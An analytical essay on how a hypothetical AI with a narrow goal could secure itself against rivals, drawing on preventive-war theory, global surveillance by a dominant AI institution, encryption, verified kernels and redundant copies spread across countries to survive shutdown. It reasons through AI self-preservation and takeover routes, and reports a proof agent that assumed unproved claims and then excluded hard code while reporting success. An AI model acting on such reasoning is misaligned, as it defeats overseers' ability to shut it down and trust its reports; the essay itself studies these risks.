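An agent that detects rivals early can leave everyone else alone until somebody starts building one. It then only has to be stronger than the rival is when it acts, rather than stronger than the rival could eventually become. If it notices a rival with strength y that doubles every d weeks, and takes w weeks to respond, it needs a strength of

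y·2^(w/d)

Suppose the agent notices the rival when the rival's strength is 0.01 units, and takes 12 weeks to respond. If the rival doubles every four weeks, the agent needs 0.08 units. If the rival doubles every week, the agent needs about 41. The agent therefore has to guess how fast the rival will grow, though it no longer has to guess the rival's final strength.

The agent also has to notice the rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity, but outsiders have much more trouble finding out which algorithms it runs. An agent that can't rely on detection has to choose between building a huge margin of strength and acting on suspicion.

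### Why a promise may not be enough

Preventive action harms both sides, so both would seem to gain from a deal in which the rising side promised not to abuse its future strength. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such a deal can fail even if each side understands the other perfectly.

In his model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 today and a higher probability p2 from the next period on. The states value a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff today, and a war reduces the declining state's payoff by C.

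Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the other will give up without fighting, which is p2 + C·(1 − δ). Today, the most it can offer is to let the declining state have everything for one period. The declining state still does better by attacking if

δ·p2 − p1 > C·(1 − δ)²

Let δ be 0.9, so that a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10 today, and let C be 2 and p1 be 30 per cent. The declining state then expects 5 from attacking now. If p2 is 60 per cent, the best offer is worth only 2.8 to it, so it attacks. If p2 is 35 per cent, the best offer is worth 5.05, just enough to prevent an attack.

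In the first case, both states could do better than war. If the rising state always let the declining state have 60 per cent, the declining state would get 6 and the rising state 4, whereas war would bring the rising state at most 3. But after the shift in power, the rising state could demand 80 per cent for itself, and nobody could hold it to a promise to take less. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

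He stresses that the declining state attacks because it expects a bad peace once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind both surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

A future AI could go from having no power to having almost all of it. The people building it might promise that it will leave the red-car AI alone, but they might not be able to control it, and the red-car AI couldn't punish them for breaking the promise if it no longer existed. The red-car AI has an advantage over Fearon's declining state because it could accept a peace that left it only one car and a garage. A rival that wanted everything else might agree to this, but it could change its mind when it needed the land.

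The same problem could make countries fight over who builds a superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first country to build one will probably gain a decisive advantage, and that no other country could then hold it to its promises. Other countries might therefore have a reason to attack before that happens, even though they would much prefer a guaranteed share of the wealth the technology could bring.

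### How prevention goes wrong

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down. The war brought down the German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies.

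In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. One of Finland's main reasons was that Stalin might use them to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which Fearon says both sides clearly wished to avoid.

A policy of prevention can also make rivals harder to find, because people who expect an AI to attack every competing project have a reason to work in secret and finish quickly. The AI will also make mistakes. If one suspicious project in a hundred would have produced a dangerous rival, stopping them all means stopping 99 harmless ones. A government might hesitate to do that, but an AI that cares only about its car loses nothing by it unless the victims fight back.

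Fearon mentions a gentler remedy, in which a rising state gives away or limits some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others make matching territorial gains. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war over AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend greater resilience, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In Fearon's model, resilience would help by lowering p2, because a state that can survive being overtaken has less reason to attack first.

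### An institution that lasts for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an agent that is already dominant could stay secure against future rivals for a very long time. They describe a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AIs, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. The AIs have to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but they don't have to be superintelligent.

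Because loyal AIs do all the essential work, other people can't bring down the institution by going on strike. They would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could have enough AIs to watch all of them. (It could also replace the entire population with loyal AIs, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this far more than stability would require.)

They estimate the cost of assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, powerful AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output at the time, and the world had only enough chips to run a few million such AIs.

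But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, the bill would be about $19 trillion after two decades, and at the fastest, about $2.3 trillion after one. Advanced AI could also make the world much richer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that even individual surveillance would take only a small fraction of what such an economy could produce. This seems plausible, although they acknowledge that the current type of hardware is approaching physical limits.

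They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from obtaining weapons that could threaten it, building comparable power, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. It would need to suppress ideas only if they could corrupt its AIs or help people develop a dangerous technology.

To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the institution's risk of failure must average about one in 10 million per year. If each of eight billion people attempted one plot a year, each plot could have no more than about a 10^−17 chance of success. That level of security may be achievable, because a serious plot probably takes many steps. If it takes 20, and the watchers have an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they miss all 20 is 10^−20.

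That calculation fails if one event blinds all the watchers at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about military control, because hacking a centralised system might do worldwide damage, which hacking a decentralised one would not. They also admit a loyal AI may not understand what a more capable, disloyal AI is doing. The institution might therefore have to ban every AI more capable than its own.

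They consider their argument about preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure that AIs can have the right goals and keep them. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up all economic and technological progress. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could stay stable for trillions of years.

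An institution can prevent rivals only within its reach. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave its government a reason to acquire them again. Any outside rivals of an institution that ruled the Earth would be aliens, who might already be stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models that put first contact billions of years away.

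The larger weakness is that the argument assumes an institution with uncontested power and reliably loyal AIs, which has therefore already beaten its existing rivals and solved the problem of its own successors. The argument makes it believable that such an institution could keep its power, but it doesn't show a safe way for a weaker agent to gain that power. Trying to do so could provoke the coalition that Fiammenghi expects to form against a rising power. An agent that succeeds, however, can improve its position gradually, first securing a few decades and then using them to make the following centuries safer.

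### What could cap the threat

A heavy-tailed belief can't extend forever if the rival has to be made of something. Suppose one unit of resources spent on defence can withstand D units spent on attack. If the agent holds a share f of all resources, it is safe from a rival with everything else when f·D is at least 1 − f, which means that f must be at least

1/(1 + D)

| Units of attack that one unit of defence can withstand, D | Share of all resources the agent needs |
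|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The agent's demand for security therefore has a limit, but the limit may be very high. If the agent stops only after taking half of all resources, the limit does not protect the people it took them from. The calculation also assumes that strength is proportional to resources, so it could be wrong if a rival has better technology.

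A head start can help while the agent keeps growing. If both sides double every year, an agent that is a thousand times as strong as its rival stays a thousand times as strong. But if the agent stops growing because it has all it needs for its car, the rival catches up within ten years. An agent with a small goal therefore can't rely on a head start indefinitely unless it holds others back or uses its lead to take control of the resources they would need.

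All major technologies may eventually be invented, a point Bostrom calls "technological maturity". An agent at that point would know D and could test its defences against the best attack anyone could ever devise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant coalition might be secure sooner, because a new technology is unlikely to let a powerless group overthrow one that has unlimited loyal AIs.

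An agent probably couldn't be certain that it had reached technological maturity. A long period without discoveries might mean that nothing is left to discover, or only that everyone is looking in the wrong place. Mature technology could also favour attack, in which case the agent would need most of the world's resources to be secure. An institution that stopped research early to protect its values from drift would remain vulnerable to outsiders who hadn't stopped.

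### What everyone else would lose

Controlling what others can do probably takes fewer resources than any other way of being safe from future rivals. An AI that tries to outgrow every possible rival may take nearly all the steel, whereas an AI that watches everybody could leave them most of it. The second AI's demand for security is modest in the resources it uses, but people would live under surveillance they couldn't end, and they would need the AI's permission to develop advanced AI, arm themselves or settle new parts of space.

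Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. It could do this if its goals included letting people govern themselves. The red-car AI has no such goal, so a vote that could switch off its surveillance would be another threat to the car. A group of AIs with equally small goals might share power among themselves and still agree to keep newcomers out. People could then be richer than they are today but still be forbidden to build anything that might one day be strong enough to interfere with those goals.

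## Can cryptography and verified software protect a digital agent cheaply?

Watching everybody is a drastic way for an AI to stay safe. It would have less reason to watch them if it could make itself very hard to attack, however strong its rivals became. Encryption comes close to providing that protection, at least for information.

### Long keys

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn a message into something that looks random. Anyone with the key can reverse this instantly, while someone without it can try every possible key, an attack called brute force. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used method, offers three key lengths, measured in binary digits (bits), and scrambles the message in a number of rounds that depends on the key length.

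| Key length | Rounds | Possible keys | Steps for a quantum search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10 | 3 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 192 bits | 12 | 6 × 10^57 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 256 bits | 14 | 1 × 10^77 | 3 × 10^38 |

Encryption favours the defender far more than any wall or missile does. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to go through every 128-bit key. Moving to a 256-bit key adds four rounds of encryption, which is about 40 per cent more work for the owner, but it multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128.

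The exponential cost curve fits cryptographic keys almost exactly. Each extra bit in a key halves the chance that a rival with a fixed number of guesses will find it. If the rival keeps guessing at the same rate, ten more bits make the guarantee last about a thousand times as long.

Long keys also help against future rivals. With the heavy-tailed belief, an agent needed 999,999 units of strength to reduce its risk to one in a million. If a rival's strength is the number of keys it can try, about 20 more bits of key length give the same protection.

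Physics limits the guessing too. A computer has to use a minimum amount of energy whenever it erases a bit of information. If it erased one bit per key, even at the temperature of deep space, trying every 256-bit key would take about as much energy as 25 billion suns give off in their lifetimes. (A computer that never erased anything could avoid this limit in principle.)

The red-car AI could encrypt its memory and plans, so that a rival who stole a disk would learn almost nothing from it. It could also use digital signatures, which show that a message comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it. Signatures would let it reject forged orders and notice tampering with a stored copy of its program. Neither encryption nor signatures would stop a rival from destroying the disk.

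### What could still go wrong

Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break. In 25 years of public study, the best published attack on the full cipher, with properly chosen keys, has cut the work only by a factor of about four. Someone may still find a much faster attack, or may already have found one and kept it secret. A general proof that short keys can protect long messages against every efficient attack would also prove that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software. Philipp also asked an agent to prove P ≠ NP within hours, and that was the only task he had to abandon.

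One kind of encryption needs no such assumption. If the key is random, as long as the message and used only once, the scrambled text reveals nothing about the message's content, however much computing power the reader has. But the two ends have to share the whole key beforehand, so this might suit an AI that can carry disks full of keys between its own sites, but not one that has to communicate with strangers.

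A large quantum computer would weaken AES, because a quantum search needs about the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search needs. At a billion steps a second, far faster than any present quantum machine, the computer would take about 500 years to find a 128-bit key. A million such machines would shorten the search only a thousandfold, to about half a year. The same million machines would need about 8 × 10^18 years to find a 256-bit key.

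The older forms of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secrets or sign messages without sharing a key first, would do much worse. A large quantum computer could break them in a practical time, and longer keys would help little. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These depend on mathematical problems that experts think neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently, but that too is an assumption. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, another candidate in the same process, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

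An agent can hedge by combining an old encryption method with a new one, so that a rival has to break both. It has to do this early, because a rival can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a capable machine becomes available.

Making a key longer doesn't protect it from theft. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and anyone who copies it can read everything it protects. If the chance of theft is one in 10,000 a year, that chance stays the same at any key length until the agent stores the key somewhere safer.

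Software can also implement a sound method incorrectly. Philipp's agents built a version of SSH, a system for logging in to distant computers, that combined the inputs to its keys in the wrong order. Every proof about the code succeeded because nobody had included the right order among the properties to prove. The mistake was found only when the program exchanged encrypted data with an independent version of SSH. Correct code can also leak secrets through the time it takes to run, which ordinary proofs of correctness don't cover. Philipp tested for such leaks but didn't prove their absence.

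### A kernel with a proof

An agent has to decrypt its data to use it, so it also depends on the computer it runs on. The most critical software is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and keeps programs apart. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. By that rule, mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines, would contain thousands of bugs.

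Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification in every case, not only in the cases somebody tested. seL4 was the first kernel with such a proof. It is a microkernel, so it leaves file systems, device drivers and most other services to separate programs.

The central proof shows that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. If the assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or read outside its own data structures. Other proofs show that the specification lets the kernel enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning one program can't read another's data, alter it or use up its memory without permission. A separate check shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

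The proofs assume the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct, and the hardware works as described. So far they cover only single-core computers, and they don't rule out leaks through timing. Heiser says if the hardware is faulty, or someone makes it malfunction, "all bets are off".

According to Heiser, the first proof took 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code, and 11 person-years of work. The 11 person-years exclude work on the general tools developed along the way, which probably explains why *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20 person-years.

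According to Heiser, the effort of verifying software grows with the square of its specification's size. A kernel with a specification ten times as large would take a hundred times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years. If its designers could divide it into ten equal and independent parts, that would fall to 110, though Heiser considers this kind of saving highly optimistic. Guarding one car may need much less software than running an office, so an AI with a small goal could have less to verify.

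Some practical evidence suggests that seL4 resists attack. In 2021, participants in a challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference tried to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded. A short contest can't show whether seL4 would withstand a determined government, but it also runs in national security systems and electric cars.

A verified kernel doesn't make the software running on it correct. Anjana Rajan warns in the abstract of a keynote for the seL4 Summit (2026) that each part of a system may behave exactly as its proof requires while the whole remains unpredictable.

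### Is AI making proofs cheaper?

Language models suit this work because the proof checker rejects their mistakes. In an earlier study, GPT-4 proved 27 per cent of 340 selected theorems from the seL4 project. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, which a company could run on its own computers, and it proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6 per cent on another set of seL4 theorems. The sets differ, so the figures give only a rough idea of the progress. The theorems were also easier to prove than new ones, because people had already worked out what to prove and which intermediate results would help.

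The cost of automated proof is also falling. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI agent inspect, repair and rearrange a proof much as a programmer edits code. The agent solved 60 per cent of 280 difficult tasks, some of them from the Linux kernel, at about half the cost of the previous best system, which solved 47 per cent. *RAIN* (2026) found that general-purpose coding agents already do very well on a sample of such theorems, although its specialised system was significantly cheaper to run.

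Verifying a whole system is harder than proving single theorems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* how they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small kernel used for teaching at MIT, and a few simple programs that run on it.

| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
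| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 1.3 million lines, written by AI agents |
| Human labour | 11 person-years, without general tools | two people over 102 days |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Start-up code | assumed correct | proved |
| One program can't read another's secrets | proved later, for some processors | not proved |

The AI subscriptions for verifying xv6 cost less than $3,000, not counting the computers the researchers rented. If both researchers worked on it full-time throughout, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the labor that seL4 took. The xv6 theorem covers less in one respect, because it leaves out confidentiality. But xv6 was also harder to verify in some ways, because its designers didn't plan for verification and it runs on several cores at once.

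People still had a lot to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and typed about 160,000 words of instructions. Near the end, they found that their theorem about surviving a crash was empty because it assumed the computer started with a fresh disk each time. An agent had written down this assumption in a long design document, but neither researcher had read that part.

Philipp had a similar experience. When one of his agents couldn't prove a claim, it told the prover to assume the claim was true and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded difficult code from the proof. He estimates that AI reduced the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one program that took about six hours of supervision and would have taken a junior developer six weeks, a comparison he calls illustrative. Most of the software in his collection has been proved only not to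 fail while running, which is much weaker than a proof that it computes the right thing.

Failed attempts at verification can also be expensive. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents could build and verify whole collections of code. For three of the four agents, the typical unfinished attempt cost more than the typical success ($53 compared with $43 for GPT-5.5), because the agents kept working on proofs they never completed.

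These results make it likely that a capable AI could verify a small set of critical programs with very few resources by the standards of a company or a state. The work takes computing time, threatens nobody and doesn't have to be redone each year. But a proof that a kernel keeps programs apart doesn't cover those programs' goals. A verified kernel could run a neural network as its designers intended, and nobody yet knows how to write a specification for whether the network still wants the car red.

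### Searching for the last flaw

Most software has no such proof, so its owners and their enemies both search it for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the balance between the two sides can change a great deal when both search harder. In the formula x/(x + y) from the discussion of arms races, by contrast, doubling both sides' strength leaves the result the same.

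In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, which it then repairs. A flaw that only the attacker knows about is called a zero day. If neither side can find more than N, the attacker can expect to have

S = A·(N − D)/N

zero days, which is the number it finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. If both sides find x flaws, this becomes x·(1 − x/N). It rises until each side has found half the flaws and then falls to zero. The table shows the results for ten flaws.

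| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one | Zero days if the attacker finds all ten flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% | 7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in invasions. If the defending army is too small to cover a long border, a larger attacking force can send more troops through the gaps, but a defender with enough soldiers can cover the whole border.

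Once the defender has repaired all ten flaws, it no longer matters how hard the attacker searches. The defender's security changes from relative to absolute, at least against this kind of attack.

The third column is less encouraging. Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero days, but an attacker may need only one. As each side goes from finding five flaws to finding nine, the expected number of zero days falls by almost two thirds, yet the attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of having at least one. An agent that must avoid even a single break-in gains very little from searching until it has found almost every flaw. Proofs are especially valuable to such an agent because they can rule out every flaw of a certain kind without anyone finding them one by one.

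### When more effort doesn't help the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must be able to make any single point safe by covering it fully, and to cover every point if it invests enough. If it invests less, the attacker must be likely to find a gap. The attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point and fail only if it fails at all of them.

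Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Then 4 per cent of the missiles get through on average, so if both sides grow a hundredfold, the expected number of hits rises from 0.4 out of ten missiles to 40 out of a thousand. To prevent this, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

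Software can fail to meet the condition too, because people keep changing it. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If each month's updates introduce ten flaws and the defender finds eight, the defender falls further behind every month. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Attackers who trick people into letting them in don't need a flaw in the software.

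### Who is ahead in 2026?

In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated searches for software flaws had an ambiguous short-term effect. Automation multiplies both sides' efforts, which helps attackers at first, but both sides' tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Philipp thinks AI now puts some defenders at a disadvantage because the most advanced models already find exploitable flaws, and people who rely on slow methods of checking their software can't keep up.

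The xv6 project shows what defenders can do with the same technology. The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, or 1.5 per thousand lines, which is within Heiser's rule of thumb. Several could crash the kernel, and one could kill a program that hadn't started yet. The proof also exposed an error in the formal description of the processor, which the researchers had taken from the organisation that maintains the standard. Not all of these bugs would have been useful to an attacker, but a defender needs to remove all of them to reach the bottom of the table.

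The project also addresses the problem of new flaws. Every change to xv6 alters the compiled program and breaks parts of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for a new version 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, an agent typically needed 35 minutes, and the longest update took about 12 hours. An owner who installed each new version only after its proof was ready would never add a flaw of the kinds the proof covers.

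But xv6 is tiny. When attackers and defenders both put in more effort, the defender may already benefit in systems small enough to verify completely, while the attacker probably still benefits in software with millions of lines. An AI that depends on ordinary computers and networks could therefore become less safe for some years as everyone's tools improve, even if it eventually becomes much safer.

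### What lies outside the proof

Even the most secure software runs on a physical machine. Chips wear out, and the few factories that can make the best ones depend on suppliers around the world. A mathematical proof about a program doesn't protect it from a hidden defect in the processor, a fire in the data centre or a missile that gets past the centre's defences. An agent also can't encrypt physical property, such as a car.

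People are another vulnerability, because they install the machines, repair the cooling and hold the keys to the building. An employee can make a mistake, take a bribe or decide that the AI shouldn't be running, and a longer cryptographic key makes none of these less likely. The AI could divide a secret among several people so that none of them can use it alone, but they could still agree to switch the AI off.

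Kaashoek and Zeldovich included power failures in their model, and their theorem covers what happens to stored files when the computer restarts. But the theorem restricts only what the system may do and doesn't require it to do anything, so a computer that nobody ever switches on again still satisfies it. To be sure of electricity, new chips and repairs, the red-car AI would need either people to keep providing them or its own machines to do the same work. Those machines would take land, metal and energy that people also want.

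## How much security do copies in many places provide?

A fire that destroys a data centre matters much less if the same programs are also running in another city, so copies look like an easy defence against the physical dangers that encryption and proofs don't cover. Reliability engineers, who study how often systems with spare parts fail, have worked out when copies help.

### Separate failures and shared ones

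Suppose each copy has a 0.1 chance of being destroyed over some period. If the copies fail independently, as Sandberg and Armstrong assumed, the chance of losing all N of them is 0.1^N, so with six copies the risk is one in a million.

The calculation changes if some failures are common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent copies at once. Engineers often describe these with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that strike the whole group. If beta is 1 per cent, 0.001 of each copy's 0.1 risk comes from events that destroy every copy. The chance of losing everything is then

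R = c + (1 − c)·i^N

where c is the chance of a shared event and i is the chance that a copy fails by itself if there is none. With c at 0.001, i is 0.0991.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, beta = 0 | Beta = 1% | Beta = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0182 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

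When beta is 1 per cent, the third copy cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was with two. All further copies together can only halve the remaining risk, so a million copies would still leave a risk of 0.001.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives 1 to 10 per cent as the usual range of beta for well-designed equipment. Beta is higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a scoring method in which engineers grade a system from A to E in eight categories. The method gives a beta of 30 per cent for a system with the worst grade in every category, and 0.1 per cent even for one with the best.

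An agent would have trouble estimating its own beta. Engineers generally know a lot about how often single components fail but very little about shared failures, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that its beta is 0.1 per cent, but thinks it might be 30 per cent. However many copies it makes, it still faces a risk of about 0.003 of losing them all, and 97 per cent of that risk comes from the 30 per cent case, which it considers unlikely.

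Shared events don't always destroy everything. Suppose one kind of event has a 0.001 chance of happening and destroys every copy, while another has a 0.004 chance and destroys each copy with a probability of one half. Both have a 0.001 chance of destroying any given pair. With ten copies, the first still has a 0.001 chance of destroying them all, but the second has only about a one in 256,000 chance. Lagos and Ávila compare several models that also agree on every pair of components. For 30 components with a beta of 50 per cent, the first failure disables an average of about two components in one model and 15 in another. An agent that has only seen pairs of copies fail therefore can't tell how much a tenth copy would help.

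### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A computer can also use copies to correct errors. If it stores each bit three times and uses the majority value, it gets the bit wrong only when at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of error, that happens about three times in 10,000.

Error-correcting codes protect data with less storage than full copies need. For example, a computer can store two blocks of data and a third block that records, for each position, whether the first two agree. It can then reconstruct any one lost block from the other two. The third block adds 50 per cent to the storage needed, whereas a second copy of everything would add 100 per cent. As *AGI and Lock-in* explains, for long enough messages a good code can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes while increasing the amount of data only by a small constant factor.

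Computing reliably is harder than storing data, because the parts that correct errors also make them. John von Neumann worked on this problem in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. He considered a simple memory that keeps a signal going round a loop and gets it wrong with probability ε each time. After s rounds, its chance of being right is

1/2 + (1/2)·(1 − 2ε)^s

With ε at 0.5 per cent, this is 68 per cent after 100 rounds and about 50 per cent after 1,000, at which point the memory is no better than a coin toss.

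Von Neumann's first remedy was to do every step in triplicate and take the majority result. This can keep errors under control only if each part fails less than one time in six. Each further step also roughly triples the number of parts needed, so a calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 parts.

His better method carries each signal on a bundle of lines. The signal means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, other parts push the bundle back towards whichever state most of its lines are in. With ε at 0.5 per cent, the chance of a malfunction falls from about 3 per cent with 1,000 lines to about 3 in 10 billion with 10,000. But if ε is above about 1.07 per cent, no number of lines is enough.

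Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that had to run for eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of 14,000 lines, which he thought impractical at the time. But making the bundles 25 per cent larger would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable. Modern hardware makes so few errors that computers rarely need such methods.

These results assume that each part fails independently of the others. Von Neumann acknowledged that letting failures depend on one another would be "a good deal more realistic", but he kept the simpler assumption.

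### The argument in "AGI and Lock-in"

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use error correction to argue that an institution run by AIs could be extremely stable. They accept that only small hardware errors can fairly be assumed to be independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once, so no error-correcting code inside that computer can help. The institution should therefore keep its information in many distant places and replace any copy it loses. It could do the same with its AI systems and the resources it would need to rebuild. They conclude that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could then destroy the institution.

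They don't think natural catastrophes are much of a threat. They cite Ord's estimate that a natural disaster has about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Even if an AI institution faced the same risk every century, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. Its real risk might be lower, because pandemics don't infect computers and an AI with nuclear power could survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption.

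Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent undesirable lock-in, agrees with the argument and wants to weaken the stability it describes. It has proposed such measures as restarting AI systems regularly or designing them to wear out. It also says nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since *AGI and Lock-in*, so few people may have tested the argument.

I find the argument convincing for accidents. But its exception for "intelligent action" is very large for an agent that, unlike the dominant institution in the argument, still has rivals.

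### What archivists worry about

People who preserve digital records for the long term already rely on copies in many places. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* models the effects of correlated faults and of latent faults, those that nobody has noticed yet. An archive can't repair a damaged copy until it finds the damage, and it may lose the good copy in the meantime.

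A rough calculation shows why checking matters. Suppose an archive has two copies and each suffers a fault at a rate of λ per year. If damage goes unrepaired for w years on average, the chance of losing both copies in a year is about

2·λ²·w

With λ at 0.1, this is about one in 2,600 if the archive repairs damage after a week. If it checks its copies only once a year, the average delay is half a year and the chance rises to one in 100. More frequent checks can therefore reduce the risk 26-fold without adding copies.

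Checks and repairs take money every year. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* considers economic faults the biggest threat to preservation. When one owner pays for all the copies, running out of money is a common-cause failure. Many organisations may be unable to afford continuous copying between distant sites over the long term. The red-car AI might give up little that it values by paying for storage, but it would still need an income.

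### An attacker looks for what the copies share

An earthquake doesn't choose its target, but an intelligent attacker can look for whatever the copies have in common. Suppose destroying one copy costs the attacker a, and exploiting a weakness that all of them share costs A. The cheapest way to destroy N copies then costs

min(a·N, A)

If a is 1 and A is 5, each of the first five copies makes the attack harder, but a sixth does not. After that, the agent can become safer only by removing the shared weakness.

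If every copy runs identical software, a flaw in one is in all of them. Verification can remove some of these flaws. Diversity, such as using programs from different designers, can also help, although *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) says that it never removes common-cause failures completely. For an AI, diversity has a drawback that it doesn't have for a pump or a valve. If two copies think differently enough that no single argument or input could mislead both, they may also disagree about what counts as a red car. The agent can instead run the same mind on different kinds of hardware and operating systems, but any flaw in the mind itself is still in every copy.

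All the copies also need electricity and replacement chips. If each site loses 20 per cent of its remaining machines a year and nobody can supply new ones, every site has about 11 per cent left after ten years, whether there are three sites or a hundred.

### When governments act together

Spreading copies across countries protects an agent from a single government. If each of ten governments independently has a 50 per cent chance of shutting down the copy on its territory, the chance that all ten do so is about one in 1,000. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that they agree to act together, the risk of losing every copy is at least 5 per cent.

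Police forces already cooperate against online services that operate in many countries. In December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 large "booters", sites that flood other people's websites with traffic for a fee. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 23 of the 48 services did not return. The others typically returned within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits.

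The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent and recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been the usual decline around Christmas. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, but all of those services returned, typically within two days. The seizures had little effect on the number of attacks.

The market as a whole was therefore much harder to destroy than the services in it. That kind of resilience does little for an agent that cares about one particular car, because the agent gains nothing if a different one takes its place. The services were also less independent than they looked. Some small booters relied on larger ones to carry out their attacks, and American companies that hosted booter sites or registered their domain names helped the police redirect visitors.

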